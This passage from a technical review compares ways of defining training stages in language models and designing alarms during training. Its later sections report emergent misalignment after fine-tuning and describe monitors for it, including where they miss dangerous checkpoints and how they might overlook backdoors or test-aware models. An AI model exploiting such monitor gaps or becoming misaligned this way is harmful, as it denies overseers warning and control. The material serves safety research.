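The results form a map with time on one axis and smoothing width on the other. *A multivariate index for estimating seasonal shifts from temperature curves* (2026) colours a point blue if the whole interval is above zero, red if it is below zero, and pink if it contains zero. A significant peak appears as blue followed by red in the same row. The software package described in *Multimode* (2018) adds a fourth category for points with too little data. Much of the language run before step 900 would fall into this category if the checkpoints were 100 steps apart.

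On such a map, LM3 should be red between two blue areas, at least for small h, but this depends on the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 and checkpoints are 0.05 log units apart, the estimated slope in LM3 is at most 0.6 of its own standard deviations below zero at any smoothing width. Narrower smoothing makes the slope more negative but increases its noise faster. The maximum rises to 1.1 standard deviations with checkpoints every 100 steps and to 3.4 with checkpoints every 10 steps. At this noise level, a single run would show a significant fall only with checkpoints every 10 steps, and only if the errors were independent.

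Pink areas mean that the data don't establish a rise or a fall, which can happen because the curve is flat or because the estimates are poor. A plateau rule places a boundary where the slope is near zero, so treating every pink area as a plateau would add stages without evidence for them. The second derivative provides a better test for a pause such as the one at step 900. The slope has a minimum where the second derivative changes from negative to positive, so a significant negative area followed by a significant positive one is evidence of a pause. *A Review of Kernel Density Estimation with Applications to Econometrics* notes that zero crossings of higher derivatives can identify structures.

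A map also contains many tests. With 100 times and 20 widths, it has 2,000 intervals. If the true curve were flat, about 100 of these 95 percent intervals would exclude zero by chance. *A multivariate index for estimating seasonal shifts from temperature curves* therefore resamples the data to find a larger q, which approximately corrects for the number of tests across the map. *Advanced Distribution Theory for Significance in Scale Space* (2025) still doesn't treat SiZer as a fully valid testing procedure. The map is safer for rejecting doubtful stage boundaries than for proving that the remaining ones are real.

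Some features are significant only in part of the map. In an example in *Multimode*, the main peak appears at every width and a second peak at several. A third and fourth are significant only at some widths, and only with one of two ways of computing the intervals. The number of peaks is still a matter of choice, but readers can see how much each peak depends on the settings. *The Jensen Effect and Functional Single Index Models* avoids choosing a width by basing a single test on the largest value of its statistic over the whole range of widths.

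### Persistence

Instead of a single count, a researcher could report how much smoothing it takes to remove each boundary, and rank the boundaries by that amount. With Gaussian smoothing, the number of turning points never rises as h increases. *The circular SiZer, inferred persistence of shape parameters* (2014) uses this property to define a feature's persistence as the amount of smoothing needed to remove it.

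In the language run, the fall in LM3 has a persistence of about 0.14. This number isn't enough by itself to show that the fall is real, because in the illustration with noise, LM5 still has an average of 2.6 false turning points at that width and 1.4 at 0.2. Noise on a flat stretch can therefore survive more smoothing than a real but short event between two steep rises. *The circular SiZer, inferred persistence of shape parameters* deals with noise by counting only features that are statistically significant at each width. With the noise assumed here, this would exclude most of the false turns in LM5, but it would usually exclude the fall in LM3 as well.

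Persistence can also refer to height. In a run with one peak followed by one trough, it is the difference in height between them, which is how far the curve would have to change for both to disappear. The LLC falls by 1.57 in LM3, less than the 2.8 by which two independent estimates with a noise of 2 typically differ. In the regression run, it falls by 56 between steps 40,000 and 320,000, more than 13 times the average standard deviation of repeated estimates. No reasonable noise threshold would remove that fall, although a reasonable threshold could still remove the pause at step 126,000 in the middle of it.

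*A novel characterization of structures in smooth regression curves* (2023) develops a significance measure from persistent homology, the mathematical study of which features survive as a threshold changes. It applies the measure to a curve's rises and falls, the direction in which it bends, and its number of peaks, and compares the results with SiZer maps. According to the paper, conventional SiZer works only with Gaussian smoothing. A researcher who had smoothed the LLC in some other way would need a different method or a second round of smoothing.

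### Repeats over random seeds

Neither method can distinguish a real event from an error that is large in one run, but training again with other seeds can, if false boundaries are rare enough in each run. With h = 0.1, noise of 2 and checkpoints 0.05 log units apart, LM2 has 0.8 false turning points on average. They come in pairs, a peak and then a trough, so about a third of runs would have a false dip somewhere in LM2. The chance of finding one in all five runs would be about 1 in 300, and much smaller if the dips also had to occur at about the same step. LM3 appears in all five language runs, which is therefore strong evidence that independent noise did not cause it.

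With h = 0.05, the same result would mean very little, because LM2 would have nearly six false dips per run and almost every run would contain at least one. Only their positions could distinguish real dips from false ones.

Boundary positions would also help show whether the extra stage is real in the three language runs where LM5 split in two. A boundary that marks a real event should come at a similar step in each run, while false ones should be scattered. Noise on a rising curve produces turns in pairs, which would add two stages, but each of these runs gained only one. The extra boundary must then be either a pause that passed the tolerance or a peak after which the LLC was still falling when training stopped. A lower tolerance would remove the boundary if it was a pause, and longer training would show whether the fall after a peak continued.

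Averaging the LLC curves of several runs before looking for plateaus is less useful than comparing the runs' boundaries. Averaging five runs cuts the noise variance to a fifth, but with h = 0.1 and checkpoints 0.05 log units apart, the expected number of false turning points in LM5 drops only from 4 to 3.3, because the stage is very flat. Averaging can also erase real events. LM3 lasts only 0.27 log units, so if it came 30 percent later in some runs than in others, the LLC would fall in one group while rising steeply in the other, and the average curve might not fall at all.

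## Published counts for the same models under different definitions

Comparing definitions of a stage requires several groups to measure the same models, and EleutherAI's Pythia suite is the best example of such models. They have between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, and all were trained on the Pile for 143,000 steps. Each step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, so a full run covers about 300 billion. Each run has 154 public checkpoints, at step 0, at every power of two from 1 to 512, and at every thousandth step.

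### Five states in the weights

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added nine runs with new seeds at each of five model sizes. They fitted a hidden Markov model to statistics of the weights, as Hu and colleagues had done. To make the sizes comparable, they fixed the number of states at five, which was close to the best number by BIC at every size. The next table converts their average dates to billions of tokens.

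| Parameters | First change of state | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 10 | 80 | 151 | 226 |
| 31 million | 15 | 88 | 145 | 218 |
| 70 million | 13 | 59 | 122 | 197 |
| 160 million | 4 | 38 | 128 | 210 |
| 410 million | 38 | 73 | 153 | 239 |

The averages for the largest size exclude two runs that had loss spikes and took a different path through the states. Even without them, the first change at that size came at a mean of 18,000 steps, with a standard deviation of 22,600. In the 160-million-parameter model, the first change came at step 2,000 with every seed.

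Some of these boundaries may only divide a slow drift. Fitting constant levels to a steady trend produces states of nearly equal length, and the final four states in the smallest model last about 33,000, 34,000, 36,000 and 35,000 steps. The 160-million-parameter model fits this explanation less well, because its second state lasts 16,000 steps and the next three last about 40,000 each.

The same paper also describes an "initial" phase from step 1,000 to 10,000 and a "critical" phase from step 10,000 to 100,000. Elgaar and Amiri describe these phases as ending at about 20 and 200 billion tokens. The paper identifies them from task scores, probes of linguistic information and the weight states together, so they are not two of the five states. Counting the periods before and after them gives four stages.

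The dates are rough. For the task scores, the checkpoints nearest to step 10,000 were at steps 3,000 and 13,000. One passage in the paper places the second and third changes of state between steps 1,000 and 10,000, but the measured averages all lie between steps 18,000 and 73,000.

### Four phases in the similarity between seeds

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five seeds at each of the same sizes. They measured how far apart two runs' predictions are with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

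Σ p ln(p/q),

where p and q are the probabilities that the two runs give to each possible next token. The divergence is zero if the runs agree completely.

Until about step 16, all runs give nearly equal probability to every token, and their similarity hardly changes. They then become much more alike until step 256, as they learn how common each token is. From step 256 to step 2,000, they become less alike as they start to use context, and after that they slowly converge again. In the smallest models, similarity barely changes during this final phase.

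The loss falls throughout, which is possible because two runs can improve in different ways. Suppose three tokens have true probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and both runs start by giving each token a probability of one third. One run then moves to 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, and the other to 0.6, 0.05 and 0.35. Each run's expected loss falls from 1.10 to 0.81, while the divergence between the runs rises from 0 to 0.58.

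Fehlauer and colleagues identified the four phases from the curve without fixing their number beforehand. Only the boundaries at steps 256 and 2,000 are turning points, so a rule that required a turn would give three stages. The choice of tokens also changes the curve, since the similarity for frequent tokens levels off after step 256 instead of dropping sharply. In MultiBERT, a set of repeated BERT runs, only the last two phases appear, because it has no checkpoints between steps 0 and 20,000.

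Another measure of similarity places the changes at different steps in the same family of runs. Van der Wal and colleagues recorded how often two runs with different seeds gave the same answer on multiple-choice tests, corrected for chance. This agreement peaked near step 1,000 rather than step 256, and stopped falling near step 10,000 rather than step 2,000. It depends only on which answer each model ranks highest, whereas the divergence depends on all the probabilities. The researchers suspect that agreement was high early on because all the models started with the same wrong answers.

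### Three phases in the geometry of representations

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, studied the vectors that a model computes at the last token of each text. They found the main directions in which these vectors vary, and calculated the effective number of directions as

RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is direction i's share of the variance. Four directions with equal shares give a RankMe of 4, while shares of 97, 1, 1 and 1 percent give only 1.2. A second measure, α-ReQ, describes how steeply the variance falls from the largest direction to the smallest.

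RankMe drops quickly at first, then rises, and later falls again. Li and colleagues call these phases warmup, entropy-seeking and compression-seeking. The first happens while the learning rate, which scales the size of each training step, rises from its low starting value. During the second, the model's predictions increasingly match the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, comes in the third.

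The group placed the boundaries where these curves turn and did not fix the number of phases in advance. They found the same three phases in Pythia and OLMo-2, but the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model showed signs of further expansion and compression late in training. A longer run could therefore have more stages under the same rule.

The same three phases also appeared in a small linear model trained with a standard classification loss. The compression phase disappeared if all classes were equally common, or if the model had enough dimensions for all of them. With squared error as the loss, the representations only expanded. This is good evidence that the number of phases depends on the task and the loss, although a linear model leaves out most of what a transformer does.

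Two other studies describe a similar sequence. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) reports a quick compression, an expansion and a long period of learning context in five runs of Pythia-410M. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports that a measure of dimension in Pythia-1.4B drops sharply, recovers and falls again late in training. All three studies measure some form of spread or dimension, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated quantities would be.

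### Two or three phases in tracked features

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. For each feature, they tracked the length and direction of the vector that represents it at each checkpoint. Most features started to form near step 1,000, and their directions before that step were almost at right angles to their directions after it. Before then, the model mainly learned the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs.

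The group "roughly" divides training into two stages, a statistical phase and a feature-learning phase. This count leaves out a smaller event at about step 128, when features already present in the random starting weights suddenly weaken and recover. Counting this event as a boundary would give three stages.

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, also followed features but reported three phases: initialization and warmup, emergent, and convergent. A sparse autoencoder extracts features from a single checkpoint, so they trained one for each checkpoint, starting from the weights of the previous autoencoder. Their main results are for a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates.

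Ge and colleagues count two phases, with a boundary when most features begin to form. Xu and colleagues count three, largely because they add a second boundary when the features settle. They judged the phases from the features' meanings and from similarity curves, and found that most features form gradually, so neither boundary is sharp. Their examples from the emergent phase come from checkpoints 15 to 21, which are steps 5,000 to 11,000 on Pythia's schedule, or about 10 to 23 billion tokens. These checkpoints are not the phase's exact limits.

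### The counts on one token axis

*The Ignition Index* (2026) is one of the few Pythia studies that sets stage boundaries automatically without fixing the number of stages in advance. It applies PELT to a score from probing tasks at 19 checkpoints and requires at least three checkpoints per segment. PELT finds one change-point in the 410-million-parameter model, at step 256, and none in the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

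The next table includes the two-layer language run for comparison. Each of that run's steps covers only 102,400 tokens.

| Study and model | Quantity | Boundary rule | How the number was set | Boundaries (billions of tokens) | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Wal and colleagues, Pythia-160M | Weight statistics | Change of hidden state | Fixed at five states | 4.2, 38, 128, 210 | 5 |
| Van der Wal and colleagues, 14M–410M | Several scores together | Read off curves | Not fixed | 2.1, 21, 210 | 4, two of them named |
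| Fehlauer and colleagues, 14M–410M | Similarity between seeds | Read off a curve | Not fixed | 0.03, 0.54, 4.2 | 4 |
| Li and colleagues, 160M–12B | Spread of representations | Turns in the curves | Not fixed | About 4 (end of warm-up), then a later turn shown on a plot | 3 |
| Ge and colleagues, 160M and 6.9B | Feature strength and direction | Start of most features | Not fixed | 2.1 | 2 |
| Xu and colleagues, 410M | Feature meaning and similarity | Start and end of formation | Not fixed | Middle phase includes 10–23 | 3 |
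| *The Ignition Index*, 410M | Probing score | PELT | Selected by the algorithm | 0.54 | 2 |
| *The Ignition Index*, 1.4B | Probing score | PELT | Selected by the algorithm | None | 1 |
| Hoogland and colleagues, two-layer run | LLC | Plateaus | Depends on the tolerance | 0.09, 0.67, 0.87, 1.7 | 5 |

Most of the agreement between definitions is at steps 1,000 to 2,000, or about 2 to 4 billion tokens. Features begin to form there, runs with different seeds stop diverging, and the 160-million-parameter model changes its weight state. The boundary at step 256 appears in both the similarity between seeds and one model's probing score, while the boundary at step 16 appears only in the similarity between seeds. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a large peak of change at the very start of training, where the similarity curve is flat. These results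 are compatible, because all runs could change quickly in the same way.

At 160 million parameters, one study divides training into four phases by the similarity between seeds, and another uses a hidden Markov model to divide it into five states. The two divisions share only the boundary at step 2,000. The first three phases fall before that step, within the first state, and the last four states fall after it, within the last phase. The first three phases take up 1.4 percent of training, and the hidden Markov model has few checkpoints there.

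Comparisons between models also depend on whether training is measured in tokens or steps. The two-layer model forms induction heads after fewer tokens than Pythia, but after more steps. Its induction heads form between 0.9 and 1.7 billion tokens, or 8,500 to 17,000 steps. Earlier research that van der Wal and colleagues cite found that induction heads and several other circuits emerge in Pythia between 2 and 10 billion tokens, which corresponds to 1,000 to 5,000 steps.

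### Learning-rate warm-up as a shared cause

In Pythia, the learning rate rises until about step 2,000, where several definitions place a boundary. Fehlauer and colleagues warn that this warm-up may create artefacts in their curves. Van der Wal and colleagues found that linguistic representations shift at a rate that roughly follows the learning rate and peaks near step 2,000.

Learning-rate warm-up could create a boundary between stages. Suppose the learning rate rises linearly for 2,000 steps and then stays constant, and a metric grows with the logarithm of the sum of the learning rates so far. During warm-up, this sum is proportional to the square of the step number, so the metric's slope on a logarithmic time axis is 2. The slope then falls to 1.33 at step 4,000 and 1.14 at step 8,000, and approaches 1. A method that looks for changes in slope could therefore find a boundary soon after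 warm-up, even though the metric's relation to the sum never changes.

Warm-up is unlikely to explain all the boundaries. The first change of weight state comes at step 2,000 in the 160-million-parameter model but at steps 5,000 to 7,000 in the three smaller ones, which had the same schedule. The equations for Li and colleagues' linear model also use a constant learning rate, with no warm-up. Training the same network with several warm-up lengths would test directly which boundaries move.

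### Checkpoint spacing as a shared cause

These studies all use the same public checkpoints, which include none between steps 512 and 1,000 or between steps 1,000 and 2,000. If one event happened at step 1,100 and another at step 1,900, both would first be visible at step 2,000.

*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) uses even fewer checkpoints, seven, and finds that most changes in its features happen in the first 10,000 steps. Its only checkpoint inside that period is at step 1,000, so it can date those changes only to before or after that step. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) divides its 32 Pythia checkpoints between early and late training in the same way as Ge and colleagues. If it and Ge and colleagues date an event to the same checkpoint, their agreement is weak evidence of the event's exact time.

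The checkpoint schedule also changes at step 1,000, from doubling to even spacing. A metric that rises by 1 with every doubling of the step number would rise by about 1 per checkpoint up to step 2,000, but by only 0.58 from step 2,000 to 3,000 and by 0.14 from step 10,000 to 11,000. Plotted by checkpoint number, this regular growth seems to slow just after step 2,000. A hidden Markov model also treats consecutive checkpoints as equally far apart, so the change in spacing can affect its boundaries.

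### What agreement can establish

On a coarse logarithmic grid, boundaries from different studies often agree by chance. Fehlauer and colleagues used 18 checkpoints after step 0, each at about twice the step number of the one before. Their three boundaries and the checkpoints on either side of them make up nine of the 18. A boundary placed at random on this grid would therefore have an even chance of landing within one checkpoint of one of theirs.

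The agreement at steps 1,000 to 2,000 is stronger than this because it involves weights, predictions and internal features. It is reasonable evidence that several aspects of Pythia change during that period, but they may not change for the same reason, and some of the agreement could come from warm-up and the checkpoint schedule. The three phases in OLMo-2 help rule out Pythia's checkpoint schedule as the only cause of the geometric phases, but the first of them also coincides with warm-up.

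Researchers can agree on one boundary and still count different numbers of stages. For Pythia-160M, a researcher who accepts only boundaries found by more than one group, and treats steps 1,000 and 2,000 as the same boundary, gets two stages. Adding the table's other dated boundaries for that model, at steps 16, 256, 10,000, 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000, raises the count to eight.

Matching totals are even weaker evidence. The two-layer run has five stages and Pythia-160M has five weight states, but the first number depends on a tolerance and the second was fixed in advance. All four boundaries in the two-layer run come before 2 billion tokens, while all four in Pythia-160M come after 4 billion. Elgaar and Amiri take their five states from PolyPythias, so only their check with AIC and BIC independently supports that number.

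## Which definition suits an alarm during training

The stage counts compared so far all come from finished runs. An alarm has to go off while people can still pause the run, test the network or go back to an earlier checkpoint, so it can use only checkpoints saved by then. It also needs a known false-alarm rate, because people stop investigating alarms that are usually false. And it needs a short detection delay, the training time between a real change and the alarm.

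The alarm should respond to changes that matter. The formation of the induction circuit is one of the clearest changes in the two-layer language run, but nobody would stop training because of it. The measurement must also require little enough computation to repeat often, but LLC estimation took about 200 processor hours even for that small network.

### Why plateaus come late

Hoogland and colleagues mark off a change in the LLC by the plateaus before and after it, so an alarm tied to the second plateau can go off only once the change is over. In the language run, induction heads form between steps 8,500 and 17,000, so this alarm could not go off before step 17,000.

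In practice the alarm would go off even later, because the slope has to rise again before anyone can tell that its minimum has passed. Smoothing adds to the wait, because the smoothed value at any step also depends on later checkpoints. With a Gaussian average of width 0.1 log units, nearly all the weight falls within two widths, and moving two widths later raises the step number by 22 percent. The boundary at step 17,000 would therefore be settled only at about step 20,800. Averaging only past checkpoints avoids the wait for later ones, but the resulting curve lags behind the network, so the pause still appears late.

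The opening pause at step 8,500 looks more promising. A program could confirm it near step 10,400, with more than three quarters of the stage still to come. But a pause doesn't indicate what will follow it, and noise produces many false plateaus on flat stretches.

The breakthrough formula is no better for an alarm. It needs a measurement from Δ steps later, and it picks the largest value in the run, which nobody knows until the run ends. For the logistic test score used earlier, the formula with Δ = 5,000 gives step 7,090. The program can't compute the value for that step until step 12,090, when the score has already risen by 89 percent of its total gain.

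### The CUSUM rule

Statisticians have methods designed for data that arrive one measurement at a time. A standard one is CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It adds up small deviations until together they are too large to be chance. As Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains, the rule for detecting a rise is

Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + zₙ − k), with C₀ = 0.

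Here zₙ is the difference between measurement n and its normal mean, in standard deviations. Subtracting the allowance k makes the sum drift back towards zero while nothing has changed. The alarm goes off when the sum exceeds a threshold h. A second sum, with the signs reversed, detects falls.

In one of Bourazas's examples, k is 0.25 and h is 5.597. The sum is 1.57 after the tenth measurement, and then the mean rises. The next three measurements are 2.09, 0.99 and 2.90, which bring the sum to 3.40, 4.14 and 6.79. The last sum exceeds h, so the alarm goes off at the thirteenth measurement. None of the three measurements exceeds the usual limit of three standard deviations.

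CUSUM can also estimate when a change began, by taking the first measurement after the sum was last at zero. In this example, that is the eighth measurement, which is three measurements too early. A prompt alarm can therefore still give an inaccurate estimate of where a stage boundary lies.

The average run length is the mean number of measurements until an alarm. For a single sum, David Siegmund's approximation is

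(e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / (2k²), with b = h + 1.166.

For the common settings k = 0.5 and h = 5, this formula gives 938 measurements between false alarms. Watching for both rises and falls doubles the false alarms, which reduces the interval to 469. Replacing k with k − δ in the same formula gives the delay in detecting a lasting rise of δ standard deviations. When k − δ is zero, the formula becomes b². A rise of one standard deviation takes about 10.3 measurements to detect. The statistics package SigmaXL uses a different approximation and gives 465.44 and 10.38 for the two-sided rule.

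| Lasting change, in standard deviations | Average number of checkpoints until an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 469 |
| 0.05 | 433 |
| 0.25 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 38 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 |

Over 1,000 checkpoints, the rule gives about two false alarms per metric, or about a hundred across 50 metrics. Raising the threshold to 9.65 would reduce that total to about one, and the delay in detecting a change of one standard deviation would grow only from 10 to 20 checkpoints. The longer delay is worth accepting because the interval between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay for a change of this size grows linearly.

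The delay in training steps depends on the checkpoint spacing. A delay of ten checkpoints is 1,000 steps in the language run if its checkpoints are 100 steps apart. Most of Pythia's public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the same delay would be 10,000 steps, or about 21 billion tokens.

### Trends and correlated noise

These figures apply to a metric with a known, constant mean, a known standard deviation, and independent noise. Training metrics usually have none of these properties.

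Suppose a metric rises steadily by 0.05 standard deviations per checkpoint, as in the earlier change-point example. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the sum passes the threshold at the 24th checkpoint even without noise, although the trend has not changed. After a reset, the sum would soon pass it again.

Correlated noise also causes false alarms. Bourazas gives the example of a one-sided rule designed to average 200 measurements between false alarms. If neighbouring measurements have a correlation of 0.5, the average falls to 38. Over 1,000 checkpoints, this means 26 false alarms instead of 5.

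The standard remedy is to predict each measurement from earlier ones and apply CUSUM to the prediction errors. This restores the false-alarm rate but slows detection. With a correlation of 0.5, the predictions soon adjust to a lasting rise of one standard deviation, so the rise adds only about 0.58 standard deviations to each later error. The delay grows from about 10 checkpoints to about 28. Predictions that follow recent trends could also adjust to a slow harmful change, so the alarm might miss it.

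Researchers could instead compare a run with the mean and spread of earlier runs of the same kind at each checkpoint. This removes the shared trend, but healthy runs can differ a great deal. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the step at which the model first changed weight state varied so much between seeds that its standard deviation was larger than its mean. The method also requires earlier runs of the same size, which a company doesn't have when it trains its largest model yet.

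### How the definitions compare

Other rules need changes before they can run live. Researchers can rerun PELT after every new checkpoint, but its latest boundary may move or disappear as more data arrive. A hidden Markov model can assign a state to each new checkpoint if researchers have fitted it to earlier runs. Hu and colleagues' rescaling uses whole-run means and standard deviations, which are unavailable until training ends, so a live version would have to take these from earlier runs too.

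Behavioural probes measure harm most directly, but their results depend on how researchers design them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of questions. Across the eight models and thirteen fine-tuning datasets it tested, the effects varied widely between behaviours, and deception increased most consistently. Scoring each behaviour separately is therefore safer than relying on one total.

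| Definition | Past checkpoints only | False-alarm rate | Delay | Response to harm | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss plateau | After a wait | Depends on smoothing and tolerance | Long, marks the end of a change | Indirect | Very low |
| LLC plateau | After a wait | Depends on smoothing and tolerance | Long, marks the end of a change | Indirect | High |
| Turn in the output path | No, new checkpoints change the components | Unknown, random walks also turn | Long | Indirect | Moderate |
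| Change-point or hidden state | Yes, with refitting or earlier runs | Measurable on earlier runs | Short for large changes | Indirect | Low |
| Breakthrough formula | No, needs the whole run | One date per curve, even from noise | Long | Depends on the curve | Low once scores exist |
| Behavioural probe with a fixed threshold | Yes | Measurable on safe runs | Short if tests are frequent | Direct, for the behaviours tested | Moderate to high |
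| Mechanism score | Yes | Measurable on earlier runs | Short for a known mechanism | Only if the mechanism is known to cause harm | Low for scores, high for ablation |

No definition meets all five requirements. A behavioural probe with a fixed threshold comes closest, and its main weakness is that it takes a lot of compute. A sequential change-point rule takes little compute and lets researchers adjust its false-alarm rate, but a change it detects may be harmless.

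### A layered alarm

A CUSUM rule can track metrics that take little compute to measure, such as the loss, the weight norms and some internal activations, and compare them with earlier runs. When the rule raises an alarm, a program runs behavioural probes on the current checkpoint and on one from before the estimated start of the change. If the probes reveal a problem, researchers pause the run and look for the mechanism, using ablation and other slow methods.

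In this arrangement, a false alarm leads to one extra round of tests while training continues, so the alarm's threshold can be lower than that of an alarm that stops the run.

Suppose one round of probes takes 400 answers. Testing all 1,000 checkpoints would take 400,000 answers. If the trigger starts 20 rounds and another 20 run on a fixed schedule, the total is 16,000. The scheduled rounds are important because, without them, a harmful change is found only if both the trigger and the probes catch it. If the trigger catches 80 percent of harmful changes and the probes detect 90 percent of those, only 72 percent are found. With a scheduled round at every 50th checkpoint, a change that the trigger misses is tested within 50 checkpoints.

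### Emergent misalignment as a test case

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. It is a good test for alarms because it is harmful and can appear within a few dozen training steps.

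Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built a trigger for this case that needs little compute and tested it on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They chose seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each trait, they recorded the original model's activations on 150 prompts that encouraged it and 150 that discouraged it. The difference between the two average activations gives a direction in activation space for that trait.

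At every checkpoint, the monitor runs the model on 115 neutral prompts and measures how far the average activation has moved along each of seven directions. A regression model calibrated on earlier fine-tuning runs predicts the misalignment rate from the seven measurements, and the monitor flags the checkpoint if the prediction exceeds 6 percent. The seven directions are more suitable for live use than principal components because they stay fixed as later checkpoints are added.

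The group then fine-tuned the models on three new datasets, which gave 468 checkpoints. The misalignment rate, measured with GPT-4o as the judge, was above 6 percent at 217 of them. The monitor missed 4 of these and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 251. A version that used only the training loss missed 102 and wrongly flagged 40.

The monitor was accurate but gave little advance warning. Misalignment passed 6 percent in 24 runs. The monitor went off at an earlier checkpoint in 4 of them, at the same checkpoint in 16 and at a later one in 4. Checkpoints were 10 steps apart, so a lead of a few steps would not have been visible. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend using the monitor to decide which checkpoints to test, since it takes little compute.

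All five wrong flags came in runs that later passed 6 percent, so they were arguably early warnings. The other 12 runs produced no flags. But all 12 used the same dataset of number sequences, and with so few runs, false alarms could still occur in up to 22 percent of safe runs, at 95 percent confidence.

A further experiment compared training on dangerous advice about extreme sports with training on safe answers to the same questions. The safe answers moved the LLaMA model's activations 72 percent as far as the dangerous advice did, but the predicted misalignment rate was only 21 percent as high. A trigger based only on the size of the movement could not easily have distinguished the two. CUSUM would also have been hard to use in these experiments, because each run had only 13 checkpoints and the textbook rule needs about ten to detect a change of one standard deviation.

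#### Does the internal change come first?

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on datasets with different shares of incorrect answers. With only 5 percent incorrect data, a feature associated with toxic characters was clearly more active than before fine-tuning, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only once 25 percent of the health advice, or 75 percent of the code, was incorrect. The feature therefore seems at first to be an earlier internal signal.

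Each of these results comes from a separate, completed fine-tuning run. They are evidence that the feature responds to a smaller dose of bad data, but don't establish that it responds earlier in training. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which again scored zero on the main misalignment test. The researchers propose using such features in an early-warning system. The results support the idea that internal measurements can reveal what a probe misses.

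The evidence from weights is less consistent. In 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition when they fine-tuned a model through a very small set of added weights, called an adapter. One sign was a turn in the adapter's path. Researchers measure a turn at a given step by taking the cosine of the angle between two directions, one to the adapter's position five steps earlier and the other to its position five steps later. The cosine is −1 if the path is straight and +1 if it doubles back.

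*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) repeated this measurement on a model with 14 billion parameters, trained alternately on harmful and safe financial advice. A turn appeared near step 200 in the first harmful phase but not when the harmful data returned, and it did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers. The size of the gradient was not a reliable sign either. The comparison between the turn and misalignment is loose, because the turn comes from a small adapter and the misalignment scores come from a larger one. Even so, a turn that doesn't recur when the same harmful data return is a poor basis for an alarm.

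Rao and colleagues also found that the model's quick recovery on safe data came largely from a difference in answer length. The safe answers were longer, and when they made the lengths similar, harmful data could misalign the model again. A monitor calibrated on the original data might have detected answer length instead of harm.

#### Order parameters and the end of task learning

In physics, an order parameter is a quantity that distinguishes two phases. The magnetization of iron, for example, drops to zero above a critical temperature. Arnold and Lörch (2025) applied the idea to emergent misalignment by splitting the change in a model's behaviour into several components. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) summarizes their result: alignment accounted for only about 3 percent of the total change and got worse last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked.

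A trigger that measures the total change in a model's answers would therefore go off before the harmful part is complete and might give useful warning. It would probably also go off during ordinary fine-tuning, which is often meant to change a model's style.

Schreiber and Goldstein's own experiments suggest another early cue. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, and only two became misaligned with both random seeds. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, the models had on average learned 93 percent of the coding task by the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. Here, a plateau in the task score could warn of the misalignment that follows, although a plateau comes too late to warn of the change that it ends. Researchers could begin frequent tests or stop training when the score levels off.

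The alarm would not always come in time. In one run, the last safe checkpoint had reached only 75 percent of the task skill. Misalignment may also have started earlier than recorded, because a checkpoint counted as safe if 720 completions showed no statistically significant difference from those of a model trained on secure code, and a small increase could have gone unnoticed.

### What a layered alarm can miss

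A harmful change can be too gradual or too small for the trigger to detect. Suppose a network learns something harmful that lowers its loss by 1 nat, but only on one token in 10,000. The average loss then falls by 0.0001 nats, which is 0.05 standard deviations if the noise between checkpoints has a standard deviation of 0.002 nats. According to the CUSUM table, this shortens the average wait for an alarm only from 469 to 433 checkpoints, so an alarm would be almost as likely without the change. Kangaslahti and colleagues found that the average loss can conceal breakthroughs on groups of examples, which is a reason to expect such cases.

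Rare behaviour is also hard for probes to catch. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 times, a round of 400 independent answers has only a 33 percent chance of containing one. And a probe can't detect a problem that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it learned.

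Internal monitors can do some of this, but they depend on calibration. The next table gives the share of dangerous checkpoints that Nghiem and colleagues' monitor missed under different conditions.

| Condition | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|
| New datasets, same models and training method | 1.8% |
| Training all the weights instead of small adapters | About 22% |
| Calibration without harmful advice or extreme sports | 68% |
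| Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, no recalibration | 100% |
| The same Qwen model after recalibration | 16.4% |

The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned at the start, and recalibration did not make it reliable there. The tests did not cover deliberately hidden backdoors or models that recognize when they are being tested. The third row is the most worrying for a general alarm, because it suggests the monitor needs dangerous examples beforehand, and there would be none for a new kind of harmful change.

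These failures are a reason to keep the scheduled probes and vary them. The trigger is still useful because it can catch large changes earlier than a fixed schedule would.

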